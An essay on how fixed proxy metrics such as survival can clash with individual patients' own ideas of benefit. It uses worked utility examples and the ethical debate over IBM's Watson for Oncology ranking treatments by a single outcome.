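# Proxy metrics and people's own ideas of benefit in automated and clinical decisions

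## Metrics, outcomes and what a person counts as benefit

Many decisions in medicine, and a growing number outside it, depend on a single measure. A program that recommends cancer treatments, as IBM's Watson for Oncology did, may rank them by how long patients survive. An insurer may choose people for extra care by what their care cost last year, and a video service may order its feed by how long people watch. Survival, cost and watching time are proxy metrics here, meaning measurable quantities that a system optimises or ranks by in place of a good outcome that is harder to measure.

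People affected by a decision differ in what they consider a good outcome, so an accurate metric can still lead to the wrong choice for some of them. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades asking patients what they would give up for a longer life.

Medical regulators use a strictly defined kind of proxy metric called a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines it as a trial measure that substitutes for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. The glossary defines clinical benefit in the same terms, as a positive effect on how an individual "feels, functions, or survives". The "or" means that a positive effect on any one of the three can count as a benefit. But a treatment can lengthen life while making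 someone feel worse and function less well, and the definition gives no rule for weighing these effects against each other.

A fixed metric is one that a system applies to everyone in the same way, whatever each person wants. Whether a metric is fixed is separate from whether it is a poor proxy. For example, survival is about as reliable a measure as medicine has, but a hospital that ranks treatments by survival for every patient is using a fixed metric.

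A person's conception of benefit is what they count as a good outcome, including how they trade one good against another. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-year-old boy who is at the 10th percentile for height, with no known cause, and might receive growth hormone. His doctor may think that little or no extra height doesn't justify two years of daily injections and the risk of rare adverse effects. The boy may feel that even a possible two centimetres is worth it. They could disagree about the prescription even if they gave every outcome the same probability.

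The remedy usually proposed is shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient compare the reasonable options and choose according to the patient's informed preferences. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, always includes no treatment among the options and asks professionals to accept that patients may weigh risks and benefits differently from them. Clinicians can support the process with a decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or program that sets out options and outcomes and helps patients clarify what matters to them without recommending an option.

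### How a metric and a person come apart

Some proxies work well. Ellenberg (1993) observed in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering high blood pressure does nothing a patient can feel. But trials have amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new blood pressure drug need only show that it lowers blood pressure.

Proxy metrics have worked less well in cancer medicine. Regulators approved bevacizumab for breast cancer after one trial found longer progression-free survival, the time before the disease worsens. Repeat trials did not reproduce the size of that effect, found no gain in overall survival and recorded more toxicity, and regulators revoked the approval, as *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* describes. This was not an isolated case. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers 67 trials, of which 28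 used a surrogate as their main measure. Eleven of the 28 showed longer survival, and the gain was statistically significant in seven. Five showed better quality of life, though a quarter of the 28 never assessed it.

*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports the thresholds that the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses to judge how closely a surrogate tracks the outcome it stands in for. The institute looks at the correlation, across trials, between the surrogate and survival or quality of life. It treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is 0.70 or less.

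Even a close correlation may not last once people optimise the proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from advanced AI, states formally that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in past data does not establish that the policy with the best expected proxy score also has the best expected result. Acting on the proxy can change the relation, and other people may adapt their behaviour in response. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the damage depends on the errors (the differences between proxy and goal). If extreme errors are common relative to extreme successes, the top-scoring options owe their scores mostly to error. Harder optimisation then does not improve the expected result and, in the worst case, makes it worse.

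When a metric no longer tracks the outcome it stands for, the solution is better measurement. Researchers can follow patients for longer, test the metric against deaths, or count deaths instead.

Even if a system ranks treatments by survival itself, without error, a patient may want something else. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, put such a choice to 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 executives. About 60% of patients with one advanced cancer of the larynx were alive three years after surgery, but without normal speech. After radiation, 30 to 40% were alive, with normal or nearly normal speech. By the researchers' analysis, about a fifth of the volunteers would choose radiation to keep their voices. Wise, Fried and colleagues, in a letter of reply also titled *Speech and Survival*, objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. The objection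 is fair, but the proportion was similar among patients in *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, where 20% would have accepted a shorter life to preserve their voice or their earlier quality of life.

In other cancers the share can be much larger. *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences* (Martin, Banks and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues, who offered 119 men with prostate cancer a choice between two radiation doses. Among the older men, 86% took the lower dose to avoid severe bowel, urinary or genital problems, although it was predicted to shorten their lives by one year. So did 59% of the younger men, who were predicted to lose up to four years. More exact survival figures would have made the trade-off clearer to these men but would not have decided it for them.

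A survival metric does suit some patients. *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies* found that an unusually high proportion of respondents chose the longer life every time, however the options differed otherwise. Some may have done so to save mental effort in a tiring questionnaire, but the researchers thought it plausible that many simply wanted to live as long as possible.

A metric can also fit the average person but not the individual patient. In the early 1980s, rates of surgery for enlarged prostates varied widely between American regions, because local urologists held different theories about its benefits and patients usually followed their advice. Later studies showed that surgery eased urination but caused more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than doctors had realized. Patients on average wanted fewer operations than surgeons were performing. But *Medical care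 epidemiology and unwarranted variation* notes that patients differed widely in how they valued the same results, so replacing the urologist's preference with the patients' average would not have been enough.

In *Living longer or living better*, Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 survivors of head and neck cancer and scored whether they put quality or length of life first. Quality came first for 53.0% and length for 21.8%, while 25.2% showed no clear preference. A clinic's decision to put quality first for everyone would be wrong for about one patient in five and arbitrary for another quarter. Some individuals also had mixed preferences. Of the 202, 123 mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a hard treatment for even a one percent better chance of living longer. Only 95 had put length first or shown no clear preference, so at least 28 of those who put quality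 first must have agreed too. Most of the survivors were free of tumours, and people actually facing the choice might answer differently.

Better measurement will not always close the gap between a fixed metric and what patients want. Patients' wishes can be measured, up to a point, but the results differ from patient to patient, so a metric that includes them is no longer fixed. Measuring survival more precisely helps only when the problem was that the metric did not track survival.

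### A worked example

In a hypothetical choice between two treatments, A gives 24 months of life with heavy side effects and B gives 18 months without them. A survival metric always ranks A first because it counts only length of life.

Bringing in the patient's view requires a utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to a person. Expected utility theory combines utilities with probabilities. For each option, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

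Expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

Expected utility theory recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted total utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker would still prefer being dry and unburdened to being dry with an umbrella, and would prefer both to being wet, but leaving the umbrella would now win by 4.4 to 4. The recommendation therefore depends on how strongly a person prefers each outcome as well as on the order of their preferences.

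Researchers measure the weight people give a state of health in several ways. The simplest is to ask people to rate the state on a scale. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living in that state for certain and a gamble between normal health and death, and the researcher varies the odds until the person has no preference. In a time trade-off, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If every year counts equally, answers of nine and six years give weights of 0.9 and 0.6, by the formula in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*.

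With a good month, one without side effects, as the unit, the two treatments score as follows.

| Value of a month on A | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 | 18 | A |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 18 | A |
| 0.75 | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 14.4 | 18 | B |

The ranking flips at a weight of 0.75, where 24 × w = 18. Even if every measurement is correct, a patient at 0.9 who ends up with B loses the equivalent of 3.6 good months, as does a patient at 0.6 who ends up with A.

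The survival metric in the top row of the table gives the same answers as a metric that values a month of heavy side effects as highly as a good month, even though it doesn't appear to judge quality. Cancer researchers use a measure called Q-TWiST, which multiplies time with toxicity and time after relapse by separate weights and adds the results to the time free of both. *Q-TWiST analysis of lapatinib combined with capecitabine* points out that this total equals mean overall survival when both weights are 1.

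Rankings of real treatments can also reverse, though not always easily. *A Q-TWiST analysis comparing panitumumab plus best supportive care (BSC)* with BSC alone, in bowel cancer, tested 25 combinations of weights. The difference ranged from 7.6 weeks in favour of the drug to 1.6 weeks against it, and the drug came out ahead in 22 of them. Few patients' values would reverse that ranking, whereas in the invented example the ranking reverses for anyone whose weight is below 0.75.

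A metric based on average preferences can assign some patients the worse option for them. Suppose that 20 patients value a month on A at 0.9 and ten value it at 0.6. The average weight is 0.8, which scores A at 19.2, so the metric assigns A to all thirty. If each patient instead received the option that suited them, the mean would be 20.4. Giving everyone A therefore loses an average of 1.2 good months per patient, and the whole loss falls on the ten, who lose 3.6 months each. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, contrasted average benefit with individual preferences in this way, and *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes a measure of the benefit lost when individuals receive the option that is best for the population.

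The arithmetic is simple because it relies on many assumptions. Health economists also multiply a weight by time to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the sum represents what a person prefers.

The example takes the outcomes as known. Suppose instead that A offers an even chance of 36 months or 12. The expected survival is still 24 months, and the patient at 0.9 still scores A at 21.6, but she may prefer a certain 18 months to an even chance of dying after a year. Expected utility theory can represent this preference by giving later months less utility than early ones, while the plain sum cannot because it assumes she is indifferent to risk. According to Turner and colleagues, studies of survival gambles consistently find that people are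 not indifferent to risk.

The calculation also assumes that the weights stay constant. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people who become paraplegic, for whom the loss is severe at first but can lessen as they adapt. If the patient at 0.6 got used to the side effects after six months and valued the remaining 18 months at 0.9, A would score 3.6 + 16.2 = 19.8 and beat B. The choice of treatment would then depend on whether we used her weight from the day of the decision or from six months later, and the calculation doesn't determine which to use.

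Finally, adding up the months assumes that each is worth the same. A patient who hopes to see a grandchild born in month 20 values that month more than the others, and B may be worth little to her. The sum also implies that someone willing to give up a quarter of 24 months to be rid of the side effects would give up a quarter of 24 years. Some philosophers doubt that different goods can always be measured on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists incommensurable goods among the main challenges to expected utility theory. If a voice and a year of life can't be measured on the same scale, a weight of 0.75 is more exact than the preference it represents.

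### Where the positions differ

People disagree about whether a single measure should serve everyone. The figures above illustrate the case against. The case in favour starts with the fact that other people usually pay. *Subjective vs. objective value in health care*, a post on the health economics blog The Incidental Economist, argues from the payer's side that the patient's experience matters, but the money comes from taxes or pooled premiums, and contributors do not want it spent on low-value care. A common measure also lets a health service compare a hepatitis drug with a measles vaccine. But if utilities only record each person's own preferences, it is unclear what makes one patient's good month equal to another's, and the calculation for the thirty patients depends on their being equal.

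People also disagree about whether prediction can be separated from valuation. In the example the two are clearly separate, because the 24 and 18 months come from trials and the 0.9 or 0.6 comes from the patient. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of division in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*: "Prediction and preference answer different questions." Yu and colleagues also want probabilities and utilities kept apart, but they find value judgements at every stage of building a predictive model, starting with the choice of data and of what to predict, which in the example is months of life.

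Information about a patient's values can come from several sources, including the patient alone, the patient in conversation with a clinician, surveys of the general public, and software that infers what the patient would want. Clinicians' guesses are an unreliable substitute. In the laryngectomy study, 46% of the professionals believed their patients would accept a shorter life to keep the larynx and their quality of life, more than twice the share of patients who said they would.

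## The objection that a fixed ranking overrides the patient's values

IBM's Watson first drew attention by beating Ken Jennings, the best human player of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM promised a technological revolution (Lohr, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, 2021). From 2012 the company worked on treatment advice with several cancer centres, including Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, which helped to train Watson for Oncology. The centre promised treatment options that drew on its specialists' decades of experience, in a description quoted by Respectful Insolence in *IBM Watson not living up to hype* (2017).

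The doctor started with the patient's medical record, from which Watson extracted age, sex, type and stage of cancer, other illnesses, family history, test results and notes from previous visits. The doctor checked this information and added anything missing. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, take this description from the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall. The notes might mention what a patient hoped for, but the list included no question about it.

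Watson then sorted the treatments into three groups. According to Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, green meant recommended, with clear supporting evidence; amber meant for consideration, as a potentially suitable alternative; and red meant not recommended, because of a contraindication or clear evidence against the treatment. The program was trained for more than four years on American treatment guidelines and clinical experience. According to McDougall, it ranked the options on statistics for disease-free survival, the time a patient lives after treatment without signs of the cancer.

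For each option, the doctor could open supporting articles and look up toxic effects such as vomiting and anaemia. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations* adds that Watson displayed the survival rate and the incidence of adverse effects for any treatment the doctor selected. A patient who minded vomiting more than a higher risk of recurrence could therefore learn the relevant figures if the doctor passed them on, but stating that preference would not have changed the order of the list.

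### What the agreement studies measured

Researchers mostly judged Watson by how often it agreed with doctors about the same patients. The doctors were usually a team of oncologists, surgeons, radiologists and pathologists who had discussed each case. Zhou, Zeng and Li had complete data on 1,738 patients from seven studies. The treatment the doctors chose was green on Watson's list for 55% of patients, amber for 29% and red for 10%. Watson did not support the remaining 6% of cases. Agreement was 55% or 84%, depending on whether amber counts as agreement.

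Two early studies, from India and Thailand, counted amber options as agreement. The Indian study reported agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer, 92.7% for rectal cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer, and the Thai study reported 83% overall. IBM used high agreement as a selling point. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that IBM funded the Indian study and that IBM employees co-wrote the Thai one, though Di Nucci and colleagues don't think this disqualifies either study.

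Later results varied widely. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson. In one of them, from China, Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from 11.9% for stomach cancer to 95.8% for ovarian cancer. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic bowel cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after a change in reimbursement made biological drugs more widely available. Doctors switched to the new drugs, but Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy.

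None of these figures measures whether a treatment suited the patient. If Watson and the oncologists both put survival first, they can agree on a treatment for a patient who has other priorities. A patient's wishes can also lower the agreement rate. In a Chinese study of breast cancer that Wu and colleagues include, 8.7% of the disagreements about treatment after surgery arose because the patient refused what Watson recommended, and another 19.6% because the patient refused a treatment that insurance would not cover. Several studies also found less agreement about patients over 70 or 75. Their doctors may have been allowing for frailty or for what older people wanted, but the agreement rate does not show which.

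Agreement with experts also cannot show that a program is better than they are. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between delegating a task because the machine does it better and delegating it because the machine saves time or money. High agreement can support delegating to save time or money. But a program that improves on the experts must sometimes disagree with them, and then someone has to establish who was right. A definitive test can often settle a diagnosis, but there is usually no test for the best treatment beyond expert opinion.

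A few researchers looked at survival instead. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others, but the study was not randomized. In a similar study of bowel cancer, Wu and colleagues note that advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement with Watson and shorter survival, which could explain much of the difference in survival. Even without these problems, the results would have shown only that following Watson's advice prolonged life, which is not what every patient wants most.

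Watson for Oncology did not last long enough for better studies. In 2018 journalists reported that IBM's internal documents described some of its advice as "unsafe and incorrect". Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried the system and decided against it, partly because of poor agreement. South Korean hospitals that had measured agreement of about 40% also declined it. OncLive's *AI will converge with physician-directed care* reports that some cancer centres had abandoned Watson, while others said it improved some of their decisions. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. AIwire's *IBM Sells Watson Health Assets to Francisco Partners* (2022) does not include Watson for Oncology in its list of the main products in the sale. IBM kept the core Watson technology, according to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson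 Health assets to private equity firm* (2022).

Watson's problems were mostly with accuracy, local practice and upkeep, so its decline does not show whether its ranking was objectionable in principle. Any successor that ranks treatments by a single outcome would raise the same question. Researchers still evaluate such systems mainly by how well they agree with doctors, and they now evaluate language models the same way.

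### McDougall's argument

McDougall argued against Watson's ranking in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2019. Most medical ethicists now accept the argument's starting premise that two patients in the same clinical state may have different best treatments because their values differ. One person with a terminal illness will choose palliative care, for example, while another will choose more chemotherapy. Watson's ranking, however, was based on a single value, a long life, for every patient, and patients had no part in choosing it.

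McDougall also objects that the value judgement behind the list was covert, and that nothing in the system encouraged doctors or patients to notice it. The danger, in words that Di Nucci quotes in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, is that "the computer is seen as figuring out the right answer".

McDougall rejects the possible defence of Watson that the patient's values still come in later, when doctor and patient go through the list together. McDougall argues that if patients are to be autonomous, their values should produce the ranking. Patients who can only react to a finished list have a smaller role, which McDougall sees as a step back towards the days when doctors decided for them. A program that offered a single recommendation would be worse still. Later ethicists have taken up the argument, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* discusses as "machine paternalism".

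Being generic and being covert are different faults, and fixing one may not fix the other. IBM could easily have ended the secrecy by printing "ranked by disease-free survival" at the top of every list. A patient with other priorities would then have known to read further down, but the ranking would still have been generic. A program might also guess each patient's values from the record and reorder the list without telling anyone, which would make the ranking individual but still covert.

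It is also somewhat unclear which value Watson's ranking reflected. McDougall first writes that the program ranked options by disease-free survival, and then writes that it maximised lifespan. In later work, Di Nucci and colleagues discuss disease-free survival, while *Ethics of AI in Medicine* refers to length of life. Disease-free survival is itself a proxy for lifespan, and the two can differ. Doctors can sometimes treat a cancer that returns, so a therapy may postpone recurrence without making anyone live longer.

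Suppose two treatments leave equally many patients alive after ten years, but the harsher one prevents more recurrences. A ranking by disease-free survival puts the harsher one first. A patient who only wants to live as long as possible would suffer its side effects for nothing, while one who dreads the cancer coming back might gladly accept them. McDougall's argument concerns the difference between living longer and getting what a patient wants, but for some of Watson's patients, longer disease-free survival may not have meant a longer life either.

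Disease-free survival is an odd criterion for advanced cancer. Of the 2,463 patients in the largest comparison by Zhou and colleagues, 759 had stage IV disease. Most people at that stage are never free of cancer again, so Watson presumably ranked their options in some other way. That ranking may have come partly from its training. Di Nucci and colleagues write that Sloan Kettering's doctors gave the system their preferred recommendations, which would already have reflected their views about how much toxicity a longer life is worth.

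Watson also took account of safety. In one case that Zhou and colleagues describe, it advised against a chemotherapy combination because a blood test suggested poor kidney function. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the drugs. So McDougall probably simplified in calling lifespan the value behind the ranking. But the complaint that the ranking's values were hidden becomes stronger if the real criterion was a mixture of guidelines, safety rules and the habits of one hospital's oncologists, because IBM could not have summed that up in a label at the top of the list.

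### Di Nucci's three objections

Ezio Di Nucci, a bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen, replied in the same journal that McDougall confuses artificial intelligence with machine learning, overlooks the promise of personalised medicine and fails to separate advice from decisions.

Di Nucci argues that Watson is machine learning rather than artificial intelligence, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. He reserves "artificial intelligence" for machines that imitate creative human abilities, and uses "machine learning" for calculations that no human has the time or capacity to do. Most researchers, however, treat machine learning as a branch of AI, and Wu and colleagues describe Watson as a knowledge base that experts curated, with only limited machine learning. McDougall's argument doesn't depend on the label, because the same objection would apply to a printed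 chart that ranked treatments by survival for every patient.

Di Nucci argues that machine learning and large data sets can tailor care to individuals in ways that were impossible before. He writes that a system like Watson is better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of patients' wishes, and that a general argument about medical AI shouldn't rest on one version of one company's product. He is right that McDougall's evidence comes from a single system.

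But a treatment can be "personalised" to a patient's tumour, genes and kidneys, or to what the patient cares about. More clinical data helps with the first, but helps with the second only if somebody has asked patients about their values and recorded the answers. The information Watson is known to have collected did not include this. Di Nucci's point is compatible with McDougall's as a description of what a future system might do, since McDougall wants designers to build such a system.

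The most serious of the three objections rests on the distinction between advice and decision. Di Nucci argues that Watson supplies evidence-based advice, and the clinician and patient then make the decision. In his view, autonomy requires patients to take part in the decision but not in producing the advice, just as they need not help analyse a clinical trial. He adds that doctors could always pressure patients by how they framed the options. Critics who worry about this only when a machine is involved should have worried earlier, and an algorithm's neutrality might even help.

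Di Nucci is right that a ranked list leaves the decision open, but the word "advice" covers both evidence and recommendations. If treatment A gives 24 months of survival with heavy side effects and treatment B gives 18 months without them, the survival figures are evidence, and patients don't need a say in them. "A is better than B" is a recommendation, and it follows from the figures only once someone has decided how much the side effects matter. Watson gave doctors both kinds of advice. To give purely medical advice, as Di Nucci wants, a system should show a table of outcomes with no colours or ranking.

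Di Nucci has since moved some way towards this view. In a later chapter, he, Jensen and Tupasela write that Watson gives practical recommendations, so its users need to know what it counts as a good outcome. They also argue that IBM made a contested criterion the default by choosing disease-free survival. They fear that companies' tendency to choose easily quantified outcomes could silence debate about end-of-life care.

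His comparison with human doctors is harder to answer. McDougall accepts that many consultations already fall short of shared decision-making. If a patient's oncologist would have recommended the treatment with the longest survival anyway, a program that does the same leaves the patient no worse off. Two concerns remain. Patients can question a doctor who says "this is what I recommend", but Di Nucci and colleagues observe that a doctor who says "it was Watson's first choice" is deferring to an authority that isn't in the room. Oncologists also differ, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may find a doctor with other priorities, but Watson offered hospitals in India, Thailand, China and South Korea a ranking that reflected the judgement of doctors in New York.

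Di Nucci ends by warning that including the patient's point of view might make Watson's advice opaque and no longer purely medical, and that nobody could then responsibly base a shared decision on it. This warning is hard to reconcile with his optimism about personalisation. When the interviewer in DataEthics' *Bioethics Professor* asked whether Watson should therefore leave patients' values out, he said yes.

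The warning is reasonable for a system that blends survival and preference into a single score. A doctor who sees B at the top could not tell whether B works better or the patient dislikes A's side effects. But a system can display the two separately. If the screen shows 24 months for A, 18 months for B, and the patient's statement that a month on A is worth 0.6 of a good month, the doctor can see why B comes first.

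In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied that the original argument was never apocalyptic. McDougall argued that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, and that bioethicists should engage critically with these systems while they are developing. The correction is fair, because the original article also argued that a well-designed system could prompt doctors and patients to discuss goals they often neglect.

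The exchange left McDougall's claim about timing largely unexamined. The result of a calculation doesn't depend on when the patient's values are applied. A patient who values a month on A at 0.6 will choose B whether the program applies that figure before making the list or she applies it afterwards. It does matter whether she can still see all the options and all the relevant outcomes. Zhou and colleagues describe Watson as recommending chemotherapy regimens, so its list, in any order, is little use to a patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy at all.

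Timing also matters if people give too much weight to whatever appears first, which experiments on anchoring can test. McDougall also argues that patients are entitled to have their values treated as the starting point, whether or not this changes which treatment they receive. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about which treatment patients end up with.

### Measuring the effect on patients' autonomy

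Two years after the exchange, Debrabander and Mertes tried to make the disagreement more precise in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy, which separates decisional from practical autonomy. Decisional autonomy concerns how people reach a choice, including whether they understand their options and choose in light of their own values. Practical autonomy concerns whether they can act on the choice.

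Debrabander and Mertes argue that how Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, and that how it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For example, a patient who takes green to mean "correct" may agree to a treatment without realising that there was a trade-off. A better display would help this patient, but it wouldn't help someone with clear priorities if the system never suggests a gentler treatment she might choose. That may happen if the experts who trained the system seldom used the treatment.

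Debrabander and Mertes also suggest estimating Watson's effect on autonomy by measuring value congruence, the match between the option a person ends up with and the values that person holds. Researchers who study decision aids already use this measure. They typically ask patients how much various goals matter to them and then check whether the treatment fits the answers.

Value congruence and agreement with doctors can give very different results. Of the thirty patients in the earlier example, twenty did better on A by their own values and ten on B. If the doctors and the program recommend A for everyone and all thirty accept, the program agrees with the doctors 100% of the time, but value congruence is only 67%. If the program instead ranks the options by each patient's values and the patients follow it, value congruence rises to 100% and agreement with the doctors' original recommendations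 falls to 67%. Most researchers evaluated Watson by its agreement with doctors, and that measure would score the program lower in the second case, even though every patient gets the option that is better by their own values.

A fair test of McDougall's worry would randomly assign patients to consultations with or without the ranked list. Researchers would have to ask patients about their values first, because a patient who has already seen a treatment marked green may adjust her priorities to match it. If treatment choices matched patients' stated values equally well in both groups, or better with the list, Di Nucci would have good reason to say that the list was only advice. If they matched less well with the list, the distinction between advice and decision would do little to protect patients in practice. The 26 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed could not show either result because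 they measured agreement with clinicians.

Value congruence has limits as a test of autonomy. A domineering doctor who happened to guess patients' values correctly would get a perfect score without asking them anything. The score also depends on which goals the researchers put in the questionnaire. And it cannot settle McDougall's claim that patients' values ought to come first, because that claim concerns how people should treat patients, not which treatment they receive. But it can show whether a fixed ranking leads people to treatments that don't suit them, and neither McDougall nor Di Nucci had evidence on that.

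### Value-flexible design

McDougall's remedy is a value-flexible system, whose ranking or recommendation changes with the values of the individual it serves. The proposal grew out of value-sensitive design, an older approach in which designers consider human values throughout the making of a technology. They carry out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they identify who the technology affects and which values are at stake. In the empirical one, they study the places where it will be used and the people there. In the technical one, they look for features that support the values they have identified.

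McDougall criticises this work for looking mostly for values that people share. One proposal for care robots, for instance, starts from attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity, which are supposed to matter in all good care. This approach works for privacy or safety, which almost every patient wants, but it doesn't help when one patient would give up a year of life to keep her voice and another would not. Designers who looked for a shared value in that case might well choose survival, and so return to a fixed ranking.

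The designers of an urban planning simulation, working among groups with strongly opposed aims, decided that the system should not favour any group's values in advance. Each group could state what mattered most to it and judge the alternatives by that. McDougall suggests bringing the same idea into the clinic. The comparison is imperfect, but in one respect medicine is the easier case, because two patients can have different treatments, whereas the planning groups eventually had to live with one plan for the whole city.

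Debrabander and Mertes see value flexibility as fitting within value-sensitive design. In their scheme, Pugh's account of autonomy is the conceptual part, value congruence is the empirical test, and a set of design options is the technical part. On this reading, designers can still build for a shared value, autonomy, which they respect by letting the ranking differ from person to person.

In the simplest version, the program would predict the outcomes of A and B, ask the patient how she values a month with the side effects, and rank the two accordingly. The same approach could set a personal threshold for ordering a biopsy. Some existing tools do part of this. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid Following the Ottawa Decision Guide* (2025) presents a program that turns a paper worksheet into an interactive one for people with localised prostate cancer. It retrieves medical information,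 lays out the decisions ahead, helps patients clarify their values and drafts questions for the doctor. Users rated it highly for usability. But the program is designed to prepare patients for that conversation, and a high usability score doesn't show that they got treatments that fitted their values.

A full value-flexible system would have to deal with several problems that McDougall raises but leaves open. Patients' priorities change during an illness, so the program would need to ask about them more than once. Doctor and patient may also disagree about the result. If a patient rates the side effects as so bad that the program ranks "no treatment" first, and her doctor thinks she is overestimating them, somebody has to work out whether they disagree about the facts or about values, because the reordered list doesn't show which.

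The system also needs data on whatever the patient cares about. A program that predicts only survival and toxicity can let her weigh one against the other, but it can't account for her ability to speak if the trials never recorded how well people spoke after treatment. Some trials of gastrointestinal cancer drugs never assessed quality of life. A value-flexible program could ask patients how much quality of life matters to them, but it would have no results from those trials to apply their answers to.

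## The defence of one common measure for everyone

Rankings are easier to compare and audit when they use a fixed metric than when they change with each patient's values. If two hospitals rank treatments by survival, anyone can compare their results, and an auditor can check how long the patients lived. If each hospital instead ranks by what its own patients want, a difference between their lists may come from different patients, different data or a mistake. An auditor could still check the lists if the hospitals recorded what every patient said they wanted, but would have to trust those answers.

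A common measure also treats like cases alike. Suppose two people with the same illness and the same prospects want the last place in a rehabilitation programme. One describes vividly what it would mean to walk again, and the other has got used to asking for little. If places are allocated by expected improvement in walking, the two have equal claims. If the place went to whoever expressed the stronger wish, the more articulate person would get it, and later applicants would learn to exaggerate.

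This argument holds only when resources are scarce. The men with prostate cancer who chose the lower dose of radiation took nothing from other patients, so fairness was no reason to overrule them.

Defenders of a fixed metric also distrust momentary wishes. The Incidental Economist retells the case of Mr. W, from an article by Lisa Rosenbaum. He was so worried about heart disease that only a test ruling it out would satisfy him. No such test exists, and by objective measures more scans might do him more harm than good. A rule based on outcomes would have denied him the scan, and he might have left unhappy. Instead, someone explained why more testing wouldn't help, and he was relieved: "No one has ever explained any of this to me before." As the defenders would expect, his request was a poor guide to what he wanted, but only the conversation revealed this.

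Without a fixed metric, a doctor's guess about the patient's wishes may decide instead, and such guesses were often wrong in the laryngectomy study.

### Quality-adjusted life years

A health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments for very different illnesses. Many services use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to do this. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs. A drug that costs £30,000 more than usual care and adds 1.5 QALYs costs an extra £20,000 for each QALY gained. The service can then consider whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

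The weights usually come from the general public. One common method uses the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A widely used version offers five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible states. Researchers ask a sample of the public to value some of these states, often by time trade-off, and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Patients in a trial then only have to tick the boxes that describe them, and researchers look up the weight in a table.

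An average weight can give exactly the right total for a budget even when it is wrong for many of the people covered. In the earlier example, twenty of the thirty patients valued a month on treatment A at 0.9 and ten valued it at 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If all thirty take A for its full 24 months, the average gives a total of 30 × 24 × 0.8 = 576 good months. The patients' own scores give the same total, 20 × 21.6 + 10 × 14.4 = 576, because the average is too low for the twenty and too high for the ten, and these errors cancel.

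Suppose the thirty would die very soon without treatment, and the service can afford either A for all of them or a programme that would give other people 500 good months. The service can use the average to make the better choice without asking any patient about side effects. But if the service also used the average to choose each patient's treatment, the ten would lose out, as before.

A service can avoid this loss by using the average to decide which treatments to pay for and then letting patients choose among them. If A and B cost the same, offering both raises the total from 576 to 612 good months. If B costs much more, the ten are asking other people to pay for their preference, and the service has to consider what else the money could buy. The case for population weights is therefore much stronger when a committee is setting a budget than when a patient and doctor are choosing a treatment.

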